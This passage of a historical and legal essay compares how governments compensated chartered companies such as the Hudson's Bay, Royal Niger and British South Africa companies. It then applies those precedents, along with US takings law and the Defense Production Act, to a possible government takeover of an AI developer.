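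The government and the company argued about the western edge of the fertile belt until 1896, because the deed put it at "the Rocky Mountains" without saying whether that meant the foothills or the summit. Surveying the foothills would have cost a lot, so the government accepted the summit, which gave the company more land. When the fifty years ran out in 1920, surveyors had still not reached much of the belt. The company put its total entitlement at 7.08 million acres, and the government put it at 6.45 million. In 1924 they settled on 6.64 million.

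The small blocks around the posts made up less than 1 per cent of the company's acreage but brought in 19.3 per cent of the value of its land sales, Tough found. They were supposed to protect the fur trade, but the company evidently had towns in mind, since it had asked for 5 acres at Deers' Lake in the north and 3,000 at Edmonton House. During a bubble in February 1882 it sold 43 lots in Winnipeg for an average of $8,577 each. In the year to March 1913 it took £372,785 in cash for town lots in Edmonton, more than Canada's entire cash payment in 1870.

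The company mostly waited to sell its farmland. It had no debt on the land, so it could hold out for a good price, and it charged more than the railway companies did. Even the government's giveaway of 160-acre farms next door brought it customers, because settlers who had filled their free farm wanted the company's quarter-section beside it. Buyers typically paid an eighth down and the rest over seven years at 7 per cent interest. Prices doubled between May 1905 and September 1906, from $5.81 to $12.21 an acre.

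Tough added up the land department's accounts from 1873 to 1931:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from land, including interest from buyers | £13,238,754 |
| Local taxes | £4,562,563 |
| Other costs | £1,107,056 |
| Surplus | £7,569,135 |

These sums come from the company's books and are not adjusted for inflation. They include the company's earnings from lending as well as from land. They leave out the 2.4 million acres, about a third of the grant, that the company still held in 1931 and took another thirty years to sell.

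The surplus was 25 times the cash payment. The historian John Galbraith thought that nobody in 1869 would have dared to predict this, and he was surely right. But the shareholders waited a long time for the money. Land sales up to 1894 came to only £641,722, and the great bulk of the proceeds arrived after 1900. If the whole surplus had arrived in 1910, its value in 1870 would have been £1.6 million at an interest rate of 4 per cent, £1.1 million at 5 per cent and £740,000 at 6 per cent. The estimate is crude, but using the real dates would not change it greatly, and the unsold land would add little because its proceeds came so late.

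At 5 per cent, the land claim was worth about £11 a share in 1870, well above the £3.06 that a shareholder needed, though he had also gone seven years with little return. The cash and land together came to roughly £1.4 million, far below the £5 million the speculators had hoped for but somewhat above the £1 million ceiling they had rejected a few months earlier because it came without cash. The land claim they eventually received had no ceiling.

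Some shareholders got money back before 1910, because the company treated its land as capital and paid them the proceeds as it sold. By the end of 1883 it had returned £300,000 this way, as much as Canada had paid in cash, although some of those who bought shares in 1863 had presumably given up and sold them by then.

### Whether Canada paid too much

Canada paid about a twentieth of a penny an acre in cash for the company's whole territory. The price per acre is a poor measure of how good a bargain this was, because most of the territory was forest, rock and tundra, and the company could sell only its rights under a disputed charter.

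The price was high relative to the strength of that charter. Canada's ministers thought they were buying off a nuisance. If they were right about the law, even £100,000 was generous, and Canada paid three times that, plus land. But they had never persuaded the British government to test the charter in court, and given McDougall's worry about the Americans, a long case would have been risky for Canada even if it won.

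The land cost Canada less than the company gained from it. The government was giving much of the fertile belt away to settlers, so it would not have earned $11 an acre from the company's sections if it had kept them. That money came largely from settlers who bought from the company instead of getting more free land. Local governments on the prairies also recovered £4.56 million in taxes, fifteen times the original cash payment. They could do this because Granville had ruled out only "exceptional" taxes.

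On balance Canada did well. It got undisputed control of the territory for a sum it could borrow, and it owed the expensive part of the price only if settlers came, in which case it could easily afford it. The company's shareholders carried the risk that settlers would not come. A government buying an AI developer that nobody knows how to value might want a similar arrangement, but it would have to accept that the former owners could make embarrassingly large profits.

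### The officers' share

The company's senior officers in North America, the chief factors and chief traders, had their own claim now that Canada was paying for the territory they had run. They worked for a share of the profits under a contract called a deed poll. No one had consulted the people at Red River before the sale of 1863, and some of the fur-trade elite there felt that the company had sold them like cattle.

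Alexander Isbister, a London schoolmaster born in the company's territory, took up the officers' case. He circulated a legal opinion from the attorney general and another lawyer, and urged the officers to send a representative to London with authority to sue. They chose Donald Smith, who later became the company's governor. In *Alexander Isbister to Frederick Chesson, 5 July 1871, C138/234*, Isbister reports that the directors accepted that the company had broken its contract with the officers, so the old deed poll no longer held and the two sides needed a new one. He had put the claim at £120,000, and he reports that the directors agreed to £100,000.

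The shareholders, already disappointed by £3 a share, were furious when the directors proposed to give the officers a sum equal to a third of the cash, which would leave £2 a share. Opponents had organised beforehand with pamphlets and private meetings. Northcote got a hearing at the general court, and so did Isbister, though with interruptions. When Isbister sat down, the uproar was so great that he could not tell whether Smith had tried to speak. The directors won a small majority, and the meeting put off the final decision for a week.

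The officers seem to have won. The same year, the Hudson's Bay Company's *Deed poll by the Governor and Company of Hudson's Bay* appeared in London as a new contract defining their rights and duties. They had a good legal case and a practical advantage, because the company still meant to trade in furs and could not do it without them. Staff at an AI developer who hold shares or profit rights would be in much the same position.

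### The people left out

The officers could sue under their contract. The company's claim to the land conflicted much more directly with the claim of the Indigenous peoples who had always lived there, but nobody in London treated them as a party to the sale.

British law gave Indigenous peoples some standing. Under George III's Royal Proclamation of 1763, only the Crown could buy Indigenous land, or the proprietors in a colony that had them. The legal scholar Brian Slattery reads the Proclamation as recognising an Indigenous title that limits the Crown's own title until its holders surrender it, and he thinks its main rules also applied in Rupert's Land. Canada's request of December 1867 had promised to settle Indigenous claims to compensation on "equitable principles".

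The negotiators dealt with Indigenous land claims in one clause, which made Canada answerable for them and released the company from "all responsibility". Tough found two earlier drafts in the company's archives that referred to satisfying Indigenous claims "on the land". The final version was narrower and covered compensation only for land "required for purposes of settlement". A Canadian judge later held that the clause merely passed the company's existing obligations to Canada. Tough thinks that nobody can interpret the clause without looking at the whole bargain, including the company's own grant of land, and he concludes that the company was the side that gained from it.

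On 10 April 1869, the day after the shareholders' vote, Granville wrote to Canada's governor general that settlement would dispossess Indigenous people of land they were used to enjoying as their own. He said he had considered this while drafting his terms but had decided to rely on Canada's sense of duty, which he had not done for the company's land.

### Red River and the delay

The residents of Red River heard about the sale in much the same way. Library and Archives Canada's *Cultures* attributes this to neglect, since nobody had thought of including them. Canada and Britain planned to complete the transfer on 1 October 1869, then moved it to 1 December because of problems with the loan and the wording of the documents.

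That autumn Canada sent McDougall, who had taken part in the London talks, to govern the territory. The Métis, led by Louis Riel, turned him back near the American border and occupied Upper Fort Garry, the company's headquarters at Red River. By the time the company sealed the Deed of Surrender on 19 November, it had already lost control of Red River, where its government mattered most.

Riel became president of a provisional government. He complained that a "Company of strangers, living beyond the ocean" had tried to sell the people of the country. He thought Canada should be negotiating with the people of Red River. He objected particularly to the company's twentieth because he wanted the settlement to control all the land in the North-West.

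Canada would not take over a territory in revolt, and under the deed it owed nothing until the transfer. The Queen accepted the surrender on 22 June 1870 and Canada took possession on 15 July. Interest ran only from the date of acceptance, so the delay after 1 December 1869 cost the company about £8,300 at 5 per cent. This was trivial beside the land claim and probably too little to give the company much reason to press for a settlement with Riel.

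The resistance won a good deal from Canada. Under the Manitoba Act of 1870, Red River entered Canada as part of a new province, and the government promised 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. But the Act also protected everything Canada had promised the company, so Riel failed to remove the company's twentieth. The company also kept its land better than the Métis did. The government gave many Métis their share as scrip, certificates exchangeable for land or money, and speculators soon acquired most of it.

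### The treaties and the two claims compared

Canada then had to negotiate with First Nations, and between 1871 and 1877 it made seven treaties with them covering the land from Lake Superior to the Rocky Mountains. Martin points out in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies* that Canada paid no purchase price for any of this land. It promised $5 a year for ever to each person, along with reserves, hunting and fishing rights, and help with farming.

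First Nations leaders knew about the £300,000. During the talks over Treaty 4 in 1874, the Cree leader Paskwāw told a company official, "We want that money." Another leader, Otakaonan, known in English as The Gambler, said that the company had stolen their land and should keep only its trade. The government's negotiator, Alexander Morris, answered that the land was the Queen's and she could grant the company some of it if she liked.

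Canada never settled what it had bought. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told Parliament in 1870 that the company had owned the whole territory outright and that Canada was acquiring its rights. In 1882, when a different position helped him in a dispute with Ontario, he said that the company's land had always been subject to Indigenous title. The Privy Council ruled in 1888 that the Crown had owned the land all along. If the company or the Crown had owned the land, Canada had no need to buy anything from First Nations, but if the land was subject to Indigenous title, Canada had paid the company for land that still belonged to someone else.

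The Yellowhead Institute's *Corporate Colonialism* estimates that the company received $97.5 million, the cash plus $96 million in land profits, while First Nations received about $50 million in annuities between 1871 and 2021 under the seven treaties. It concludes that the company profited at First Nations' expense, though it acknowledges that exact figures are hard to establish.

The $96 million figure is almost certainly too high. Tough's 1992 article gives it as the company's net earnings from land between 1891 and 1930. His 2018 accounts cover a longer period but show a surplus of only £7.57 million (about $37 million), and even revenue before costs was only about $64 million. The 1992 figure drew on net revenue, transfers to reserves and net profits, so it may have counted some money more than once.

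With the lower figure, the company's total falls to about $38 million, which is less than the annuities. That comparison is also misleading, because the annuities are spread over 150 years. If the $50 million in annuities had been paid evenly, it would have come to $333,000 a year. Discounted at 5 per cent, those payments were worth about £1.4 million in 1871, which happens to be almost exactly what the company's cash and land were worth on the same basis. But early payments count most in this calculation, and they were probably below the average because fewer people were collecting them, so this estimate is probably too high. The annuity has also stayed at $5 a person, while the company's land rose in price along with everything else.

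The settlement can be called unequal even without relying on the $96 million. The company shared its £1.4 million among the holders of 100,000 shares, for giving up a royal grant that it had seldom tried to enforce against the people living there. First Nations divided what they received among whole populations who were giving up the land they lived on. Tough compares acreages in Manitoba, where by 1930 the government had set aside 559,301 acres for First Nations, granted 1,279,965 to the company and reserved 997,244 for roads.

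## What other chartered companies were paid and why the terms differed

The East India proprietors ended with £200 for each £100 of stock, and the Hudson's Bay shareholders got £15 in cash for each £100, plus their land claim. Four other companies that gave up powers of government between the 1790s and 1923 fared just as unevenly. The Dutch state took over a bankrupt company along with its debts. Two British companies in Africa got back less than half their capital in cash, and a third got back more than its full capital.

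### The Dutch and East African companies

The Dutch East India Company never recovered from the war with Britain of 1780–84 and survived on borrowed money. In 1795, revolutionaries overthrew the Dutch republic with French help. The new Batavian Republic replaced the company's directors with a state committee and let its charter run out at the end of 1799. The state took over the company's possessions in Asia and its debts, which were far larger than its share capital. This helped the company's creditors, but the shareholders had little to bargain with because the company owed more than it could pay.

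The Imperial British East Africa Company was still solvent, but it wanted to leave. It rented a strip of coast ten miles wide from the Sultan of Zanzibar and collected the customs there. It held the land further inland under its charter and treaties with local rulers. It expanded into Uganda, partly to keep the Germans out, but could not afford to stay. In July 1892 it gave notice that it would withdraw.

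The company and the British government took nearly three years to agree on a settlement of £250,000. The Sultan paid £200,000 for the coastal concession and related assets, and Britain added £50,000 for the interior. According to Hansard, William Burdett-Coutts, an MP who spoke for the company, told the Commons on 13 June 1895 that it had spent £612,281, or £538,000 after various receipts. The settlement therefore returned 46 per cent of its net outlay. The company had offered to take 52.5 per cent in 1893, and then paid to run the territory for two more years while it waited. The government refused its request for arbitration.

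The government could wait because the company had already said it was leaving. In August 1894 Sir Edward Grey, the junior foreign minister, told the Commons that ministers had made no definite offer because the two sides were too far apart. But he acknowledged, according to Hansard, that the company had "some claim" because of its valuable concession on the coast.

The final price reflected the difference between the company's lease, which came with a customs revenue, and its position in the interior, where it had a few outposts and a good deal of influence. By Burdett-Coutts's figures, the Sultan paid £200,000 for the lease, or 81 per cent of the £247,000 the company had spent on it, while Britain paid £50,000 for the interior, or 19 per cent of the £269,000 spent there.

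Grey also announced in the June debate that Britain would build a railway from the coast to Uganda. Burdett-Coutts congratulated ministers on a very sharp bargain, since they had settled the price in March without mentioning the railway. He estimated that the property would be worth twice as much by midnight. As a seller he had reason to estimate high, but his complaint was fair. A government buying an AI developer would have the same advantage, because its own plans for contracts and regulation would strongly affect the company's value.

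The purchase cost the British Treasury very little. The Sultan's £200,000 came from money that Germany had paid him. Britain agreed to pay him 3 per cent a year on that sum and to take over the company's rent of £11,000, a total of £17,000 a year. Customs on the strip already brought in £15,000.

### The Royal Niger Company

The Royal Niger Company governed about half a million square miles of what is now Nigeria, and unlike the East Africa Company it made money. It had paid its shareholders 6 per cent a year since it received its charter in 1886, on paid-up capital of £500,000. In April 1898 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told the Commons that the government could not revoke the charter without proper compensation, as Hansard records. In July 1899 he asked for £865,000. Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund* gives his breakdown:

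- £300,000 would redeem a debt of £250,000, which the company had raised on the security of the territory's customs. Early repayment carried a premium of 20 per cent.
- £300,000 was for "unexhausted improvements", meaning what the company had spent on government beyond its customs revenue, with interest at about 2 per cent.
- £150,000 was for land and mineral rights, including some 320,000 acres along the river, and for the disruption to its business.
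- £115,000 was for buildings, boats, stores and war material.

The company would also receive half the mineral royalties from a large part of Northern Nigeria for ninety-nine years, and it kept its trading business. Since £300,000 went to lenders, the company itself received £565,000, or 1.13 times its paid-up capital.

Several members thought this far too much. John Dillon, an Irish member, doubted that Britain was getting even £20,000 of value. Others wanted to see the company's trading accounts, but Hicks Beach was not sure they needed them. They tried to adjourn the debate for lack of information and lost by 192 votes to 103. In a later debate, reported in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, a critic called the deficit on government "bogus" because the company had been paying dividends and building up reserves at the same time.

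Hicks Beach had answered this sort of objection in advance. He said the company had spent more on the territory than its own trade required because it believed its tenure was permanent, and it would now not get the benefit of that spending. This was a good argument for paying for improvements the next government could use. But a company that both trades and governs has some freedom to decide which side of the business bears a cost, so members had good reason to ask for both sets of accounts.

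Britain borrowed £820,000 of the money through thirty-year annuities and took the other £45,000 from that year's revenue. Hicks Beach intended the Nigerian territories to owe the whole sum, so their inhabitants would pay for the end of company rule, as Indian taxpayers had done.

### Who owned Southern Rhodesia

The British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes created, received its charter in 1889 and governed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, until 1923. Many of its shareholders had hoped for gold but ended up paying for a government. *When should we expect a reasonable return on our investment Mr Rhodes?* (Chitofiri, 2021) traces their demands for a dividend from the first general meeting in 1891. In 1904 a shareholder named Humphreys told the directors that only share dealers had made any money out of the company.

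The company covered the government's deficits from its own funds and hoped to recover the money by selling "unalienated" land, which it had not yet granted to anyone. In April 1914 the colony's Legislative Council, which included members elected by white settlers, declared that the company did not own this land. It covered 114,000 square miles, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Southern Rhodesia*. The British government referred the question to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the court that Granville had threatened to use against the Hudson's Bay Company.

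*In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919) reports the Privy Council's reasons, which Lord Sumner delivered in July 1918. The company relied first on a concession from Lobengula, the king of the Ndebele. In 1891 he had given a German financier, Eduard Lippert, the right to grant farms and building plots to settlers, and the company had bought this right from Lippert. The judges held that the concession was only a personal contract, which let Lippert allot land in the king's name without giving him any land himself. The company had also never followed its terms, since it made grants in its own name and did not pay the annual fee.

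The company also argued that it had openly occupied and sold the land for years, as only an owner would. The judges answered that it had done this as the Crown's administrator. Its troops had defeated Lobengula in 1893, but a British company conquers territory on behalf of the Crown. Britain had never formally annexed the country, but the judges thought that the orders it issued in 1894 and 1898 for governing the territory had made the Crown the owner.

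Africans also had lawyers, paid for by sympathisers in Britain. These lawyers argued that the land had belonged to its inhabitants from time immemorial, and that nobody had taken it from them by legislation or with their consent. The judges rejected this argument. They ranked societies by how closely their ideas of property resembled English ones, and put the people of Southern Rhodesia towards the bottom. They also said that African ownership of the whole country would have been incompatible with white settlement, and that the Crown, having authorised the settlement, must have ended any rights that conflicted with it.

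The first of these reasons was largely prejudice, and the judges themselves called the evidence for it slender. The second allowed the Crown to extinguish a right by ignoring it. The judges did not consider whether anyone owed the Africans compensation.

The company did much better with its fallback claim, which was for the money it had spent. The judges compared it to an agent whom a landowner employs to develop an estate. An agent who has to use his own money can normally recover it from his employer unless they have agreed otherwise, and the company's 1894 agreement with the Crown had not dealt with the point. The company could therefore recover all "necessary and proper" spending on administration that revenue had not covered. It could not claim a fee for its work, and the judges thought it had been willing to govern without one because good government would make its mineral rights more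 valuable.

While the company governed, it could recover this money only by selling land. If the Crown removed it from government, the Crown would have to ensure that it received the balance, either from later land sales or, if the Crown gave the land away, from public funds. Sumner remarked that a single sentence in 1894 could have settled the whole question, and that agreement would have been easier then because nobody knew what the country was worth.

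### From the ruling to the price

The ruling limited the company's claim to what it had spent. If the company had won the land, it would also have gained from any rise in land prices. In 1893 Rhodes had spoken of selling public land for at least 3 shillings a morgen, a Cape measure of about two acres. At that price 114,000 square miles would have brought in about £5 million, although selling the land would have taken decades and much of it might never have sold.

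In July 1919 the government appointed a commission under Lord Cave to work out what it owed the company. The company claimed £7,886,117 plus interest at 5 per cent, according to The Spectator (1921). The commission allowed £4,435,225, the amount due if the company had stopped governing on 31 March 1918, but refused the interest. If the average pound had been outstanding for fifteen years, simple interest at that rate would have added 75 per cent to the award.

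The award left much unsettled. Valuers still had to make deductions for land that the company had taken for itself or given away for something other than cash (Hansard, 1921). According to the history *Europe and Africa*, the commission had also not said who should pay.

In 1922 Southern Rhodesia's voters chose self-government over joining South Africa, which meant that the company would soon have to go. As late as April 1923 ministers planned to repay it from future land sales, and Hansard (1923) notes that the company contested this. In July the two sides agreed on cash. Hansard gives the main terms of the settlement, which also covered Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia:

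- The company would receive £3.75 million on 1 October. Southern Rhodesia's new government would contribute £2 million of this and take over the unalienated land.
- Britain would not reclaim any of the £1,953,826 it had advanced to the company for war expenses.
- The company would receive half the net revenue from unalienated land in Northern Rhodesia for forty years. *Europe and Africa* limits this to the north-west.

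The cash was 85 per cent of the Cave award. Taking less could still make sense for the company, because repayment from land sales would have been slow. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the full award paid in six equal yearly instalments without interest would have been worth about £3.75 million. Slower repayment would have been worth less than the cash.

Lord Buxton, a former governor-general of South Africa, told the House of Lords that the company had been "cut to the bone", according to Hansard. He had only just received the papers and may have been too gloomy. Ministers had never decided how much of the war money they would have reclaimed, so dropping the claim was worth between nothing and nearly £2 million. At the upper end, the company received the equivalent of £5.7 million, well above the award. It also kept millions of acres of its own land and its mineral rights, which had earned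 a net £129,000 in the past year, according to The Spectator (1923).

The shareholders had still waited a very long time for a return, as the company paid its first dividend only around the time of the settlement. *Europe and Africa* puts the company's capital at £8,768,000 and the total it had raised from the public, including loans and premiums on shares, at nearly £14.5 million. The company then used more than half of the £3.75 million to reduce its share capital by a quarter.

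### The terms compared

| Company | What it gave up | Cash | Continuing income | Cash as a multiple of paid-up capital | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, 1796–99 | The whole company | No purchase price; the state took on its debts | – | – | The Dutch state |
| Imperial British East Africa Company, 1895 | Coastal lease, assets, government of the interior | £250,000 | None | Less than 0.5 | Zanzibar £200,000; Britain £50,000 |
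| Royal Niger Company, 1899–1900 | Government, treaties, land, minerals, some buildings and equipment | £865,000, including £300,000 for lenders | Half the mineral royalties from part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years | 1.73, or 1.13 without the lenders' share | Britain at first, with the debt intended for the Nigerian territories |
| British South Africa Company, 1923 | Government of both Rhodesias, claims on unalienated land | £3.75 million | Half the net revenue from some Northern Rhodesian land for 40 years | 0.43 | Southern Rhodesia £2 million; Britain £1.75 million |

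(The East African multiple rests on Burdett-Coutts's statement that the shareholders were losing more than half their capital.)

The multiples overstate the difference between what the Niger and South Africa companies received. The South Africa Company had raised a great deal of capital for railways, land and mines as well as for government, and it kept most of what it had bought. It received 85 per cent, in cash, of the government spending that officials accepted as recoverable, while the Niger company received 100 per cent and a little interest. There was never an official figure for the East Africa Company's spending, because ministers refused to let anyone determine one.

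### Why the terms differed

Profitability best fits the differences in what the companies were paid. The East India and Niger companies paid regular dividends and got back more than their capital, while the East Africa and South Africa companies paid none and got back less than half. The Dutch company was insolvent. The Hudson's Bay Company fits less clearly, since it made a modest profit and received little cash but kept its business and a large claim to land.

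The Niger company kept its trade, so the state was not simply paying for profits it took over. Profit probably mattered more because it made a poor offer easier to refuse. A company earning 6 per cent could carry on, whereas the East Africa Company was losing money each month it waited and had already announced that it was leaving.

Clear legal title also helped companies get paid, though less than one might expect. The best evidence is the East Africa Company's sale, in which the same buyers and seller valued the coast and the interior very differently at the same time. But the coast also had a revenue and the interior had almost none, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of title from that of profit. A legal right to be repaid was worth less while the government could decide how slowly to pay. The South Africa Company had a ruling from the highest colonial court and still accepted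 less in cash than its award, while the Niger company got all its accepted costs without going to court.

Rivalry with other powers helps explain why Britain wanted these territories, but it explains the price less well. Hicks Beach said that the main reason for taking over from the Niger company was the danger that its officials would start a war with France. But *Europe and Africa* dates the agreement with the company to June 1899, after Britain and France had signed treaties settling the dispute, so Britain paid generously after the emergency had passed. In East Africa, Britain was worried about France and Germany and needed a safe route to Uganda, yet it bargained hard. A government's urgency may raise the price only when the company is able to stay in the territory.

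The influence of friends in government is the hardest to judge. Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill* records a critic of the Niger deal who pointed out that the share price had risen suddenly while the government was negotiating, and that a member of that government held shares. He said the company was getting back all its capital plus £100,000, though on Hicks Beach's figures the excess was £65,000. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but Hicks Beach had given Parliament an itemised account of the payment.

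The East Africa Company had the goodwill of Lord Salisbury's Conservatives but later had to negotiate with the Liberals, whose Chancellor thought it had been imprudent to enter Uganda at all. A friendlier government might have paid more, but a Conservative in opposition in 1895 called the £50,000 "not unfair" and complained mainly about the delay. The South Africa Company had two dukes on its board in its early years, and at the 1904 meeting a shareholder asked what use they were if they could not produce a profit.

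Four cases, or six with the East India and Hudson's Bay companies, are not enough to decide between these explanations. The Niger company was profitable, held good titles and had a shareholder in the government, so its generous terms fit all three explanations. Earlier settlements may also have influenced later ones. In 1899 Dillon warned that paying the Niger company on this principle could oblige Britain to pay £5 million to £7 million for Rhodesia, and another critic put the eventual cost at £10 million. The judges in 1918 relied on the law of agency and did not mention the Niger payment. But by then the Crown's lawyer had conceded that the South Africa Company's legitimate deficits would have to become a public debt, and it would have been awkward to argue otherwise after what Britain had paid the Niger company.

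## Deciding what to take from an AI developer and whether payment is due

When Parliament bought out the Royal Niger Company, it could set the price itself, and the company could not have gone to court for more. The US government has less freedom because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means fair market value. A taking can be an outright acquisition or a regulation so severe that it amounts to one. An owner who is paid nothing, or too little, can sue.

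A government planning a takeover should therefore first ask how much it needs to take. An agency that wants to use a model to look for flaws in military software does not have to own the company that trained the model. The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Measure | What the state gets | Is payment due? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | First call on services the developer already sells | Yes, at the usual price |
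| Disclosure to officials | Information, held in confidence | Usually not |
| Disclosure to the public | Information that rivals can also use | Yes, if it destroys a trade secret |
| Temporary operation | Control of the business for a time | Yes |
| Seizure of data centres | Computing power | Yes |
| A compulsory copy of the weights | A working model that soon goes out of date | Probably |
| Part stake | Votes and a share of future profits | Yes if compulsory, unless courts accept it as a tax |
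| Full ownership | The whole company, for as long as the staff stay | Yes, though an insolvent company's shares may be worth nothing |

### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Such an order could give a military agency priority over other customers for a developer's computing time or access to its models.

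The government pays for what it orders, so no taking occurs. Commerce Department rules let a business refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its usual prices or if the business does not supply what is ordered. The second ground for refusal makes a priority order poorly suited to obtaining model weights, because the leading American developers do not sell copies of their best models. The Act also contains a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, but presidents have rarely used it since the Cold War, and a developer would certainly challenge an attempt to extend it to model weights.

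A developer's other customers may lose out without having any claim against the government. In 1918 the War Department requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, and it sued over its lost profit. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A business whose AI service slowed down because the army's orders came first would probably lose a similar case. It could not easily sue the developer either, since the Defense Production Act protects companies that break other contracts to comply with an order.

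Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let them lapse in October and November 2025 and then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) and Taxpayers for Common Sense. A House bill would add another five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still steering the Act's money to energy projects in late October, but spending money that Congress has already provided is different from giving orders to companies. Officials would need to confirm that the first title was in force before relying on it. They would also meet political resistance. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising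 industries they favour.

### Why secrecy matters so much to developers

A government may want to know what a developer is doing more than it wants to use the product. Another part of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act restricts what officials may publish, so a developer that hands over information in confidence still has its secrets and would struggle to show that it had lost any property.

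Publication is different because trade secret law is often the only legal protection an AI company has for what it has built, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process sets a model's weights. A patent requires an invention that can be defined precisely and is more than an abstract idea. Progress in AI comes largely from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which rarely meet those requirements.

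A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner loses the right to it once it becomes public. A developer whose weights appeared on the internet could not get its exclusive position back, whereas a drug company can publish its patent and still sue anyone who copies the drug. Partial disclosures are also a risk because, as Musser points out, a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate a developer's model by studying that model's answers, and somebody who knows where a developer collects its data can plant misleading material there.

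The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property under the Fifth Amendment. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which used one company's data to evaluate competitors' applications. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised to protect trade secrets. The Court held that using or disclosing data submitted in those years in breach of that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because by then the law stated how the agency would use it.

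A legislature can therefore reduce what it might owe by being clear from the start about what it may disclose. Musser suggests that an AI licensing law should not promise secrecy if officials may later need to publish what they receive. Some scholars think this would defeat any later claim for compensation. Others argue that the government cannot require a company to give up its property as a condition of a licence.

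### How courts recognise a taking by regulation

Courts treat a few kinds of government action as takings almost automatically, including physically seizing property and passing a regulation that leaves it with no economically beneficial use. For most other regulations, they apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 55-storey office tower on top of the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Court considered how much the refusal cost the owners, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and whether the city had in effect appropriated the property or merely regulated it. The owners lost because they could still run the station at a reasonable return.

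Musser finds only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, which the state could then make public. Two of the three appeal judges voted against the law, but for different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroyed it completely, so the companies won automatically. The other thought that the automatic rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway.

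A law forcing a developer to publish its weights would probably be a taking by either judge's reasoning. A law requiring a summary of its training data is much less likely to be one, as the first big AI case suggests. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, such as its sources and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, claiming, among other things, that the law was an uncompensated taking.

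On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data might in principle be a trade secret but said xAI had not shown that its own data or methods were unusually sensitive. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May. California answered in July that the law covers only ordinary commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's 22 July brief supporting the state and lists the briefing as unfinished. These later briefs concern free speech, so the appeal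 could end without settling much about takings.

### Running the company for a time

A government that wanted to control an AI developer during a crisis and then return it to its owners would first need legal authority. In April 1952, with American troops in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in labour disputes.

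Later courts have relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had not spoken, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. Justice William Douglas thought only Congress could authorise a seizure, because a seizure obliges the government to pay and only Congress can raise the funds.

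A president who seized an AI developer today would have no stronger legal authority than Truman had in 1952. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, though Truman's lawyers thought the power too cumbersome to use. Congress let that power expire the following year, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The Military Selective Service Act still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, provided the government pays fair compensation. But that act covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and a court might well doubt that a language model is either. The safe course is for Congress to pass a new statute.

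Authority to take property does not remove the duty to pay for it. In May 1943 the US government took possession of the Pewee Coal Company's mine, along with most of the country's other coal mines, to prevent a strike, and kept it until October. The company's managers continued to run the mine, and the government later argued that its control had been a formality. The Supreme Court held in 1951 that this was still a taking. The award was only $2,241.26, for Pewee's loss from a pay rise the government had ordered.

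Four of the justices in *Pewee Coal* thought that a government running a business should normally take its profits and bear its losses. If a court adopted that view, temporary control of a developer could be expensive. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, six months of control might cost the government about $7 billion, on top of any payment for the use of the company.

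*Youngstown* and *Monsanto* also show when an owner can stop a takeover instead of only claiming payment. The steel companies got their mills back because Truman had seized them without authority. Monsanto could not block a programme that Congress had authorised, because it could claim payment afterwards. Congress's approval would therefore let the government take over a developer before settling how much to pay.

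### Taking the data centres or the weights

Seizing a data centre is legally the simplest kind of taking. The government would owe the owner market value, and courts seldom question a legislature's view of what counts as a public use. If the developer rents its computing power, the government might have to pay both the developer, for the rest of its lease, and the landlord, for the building and machines.

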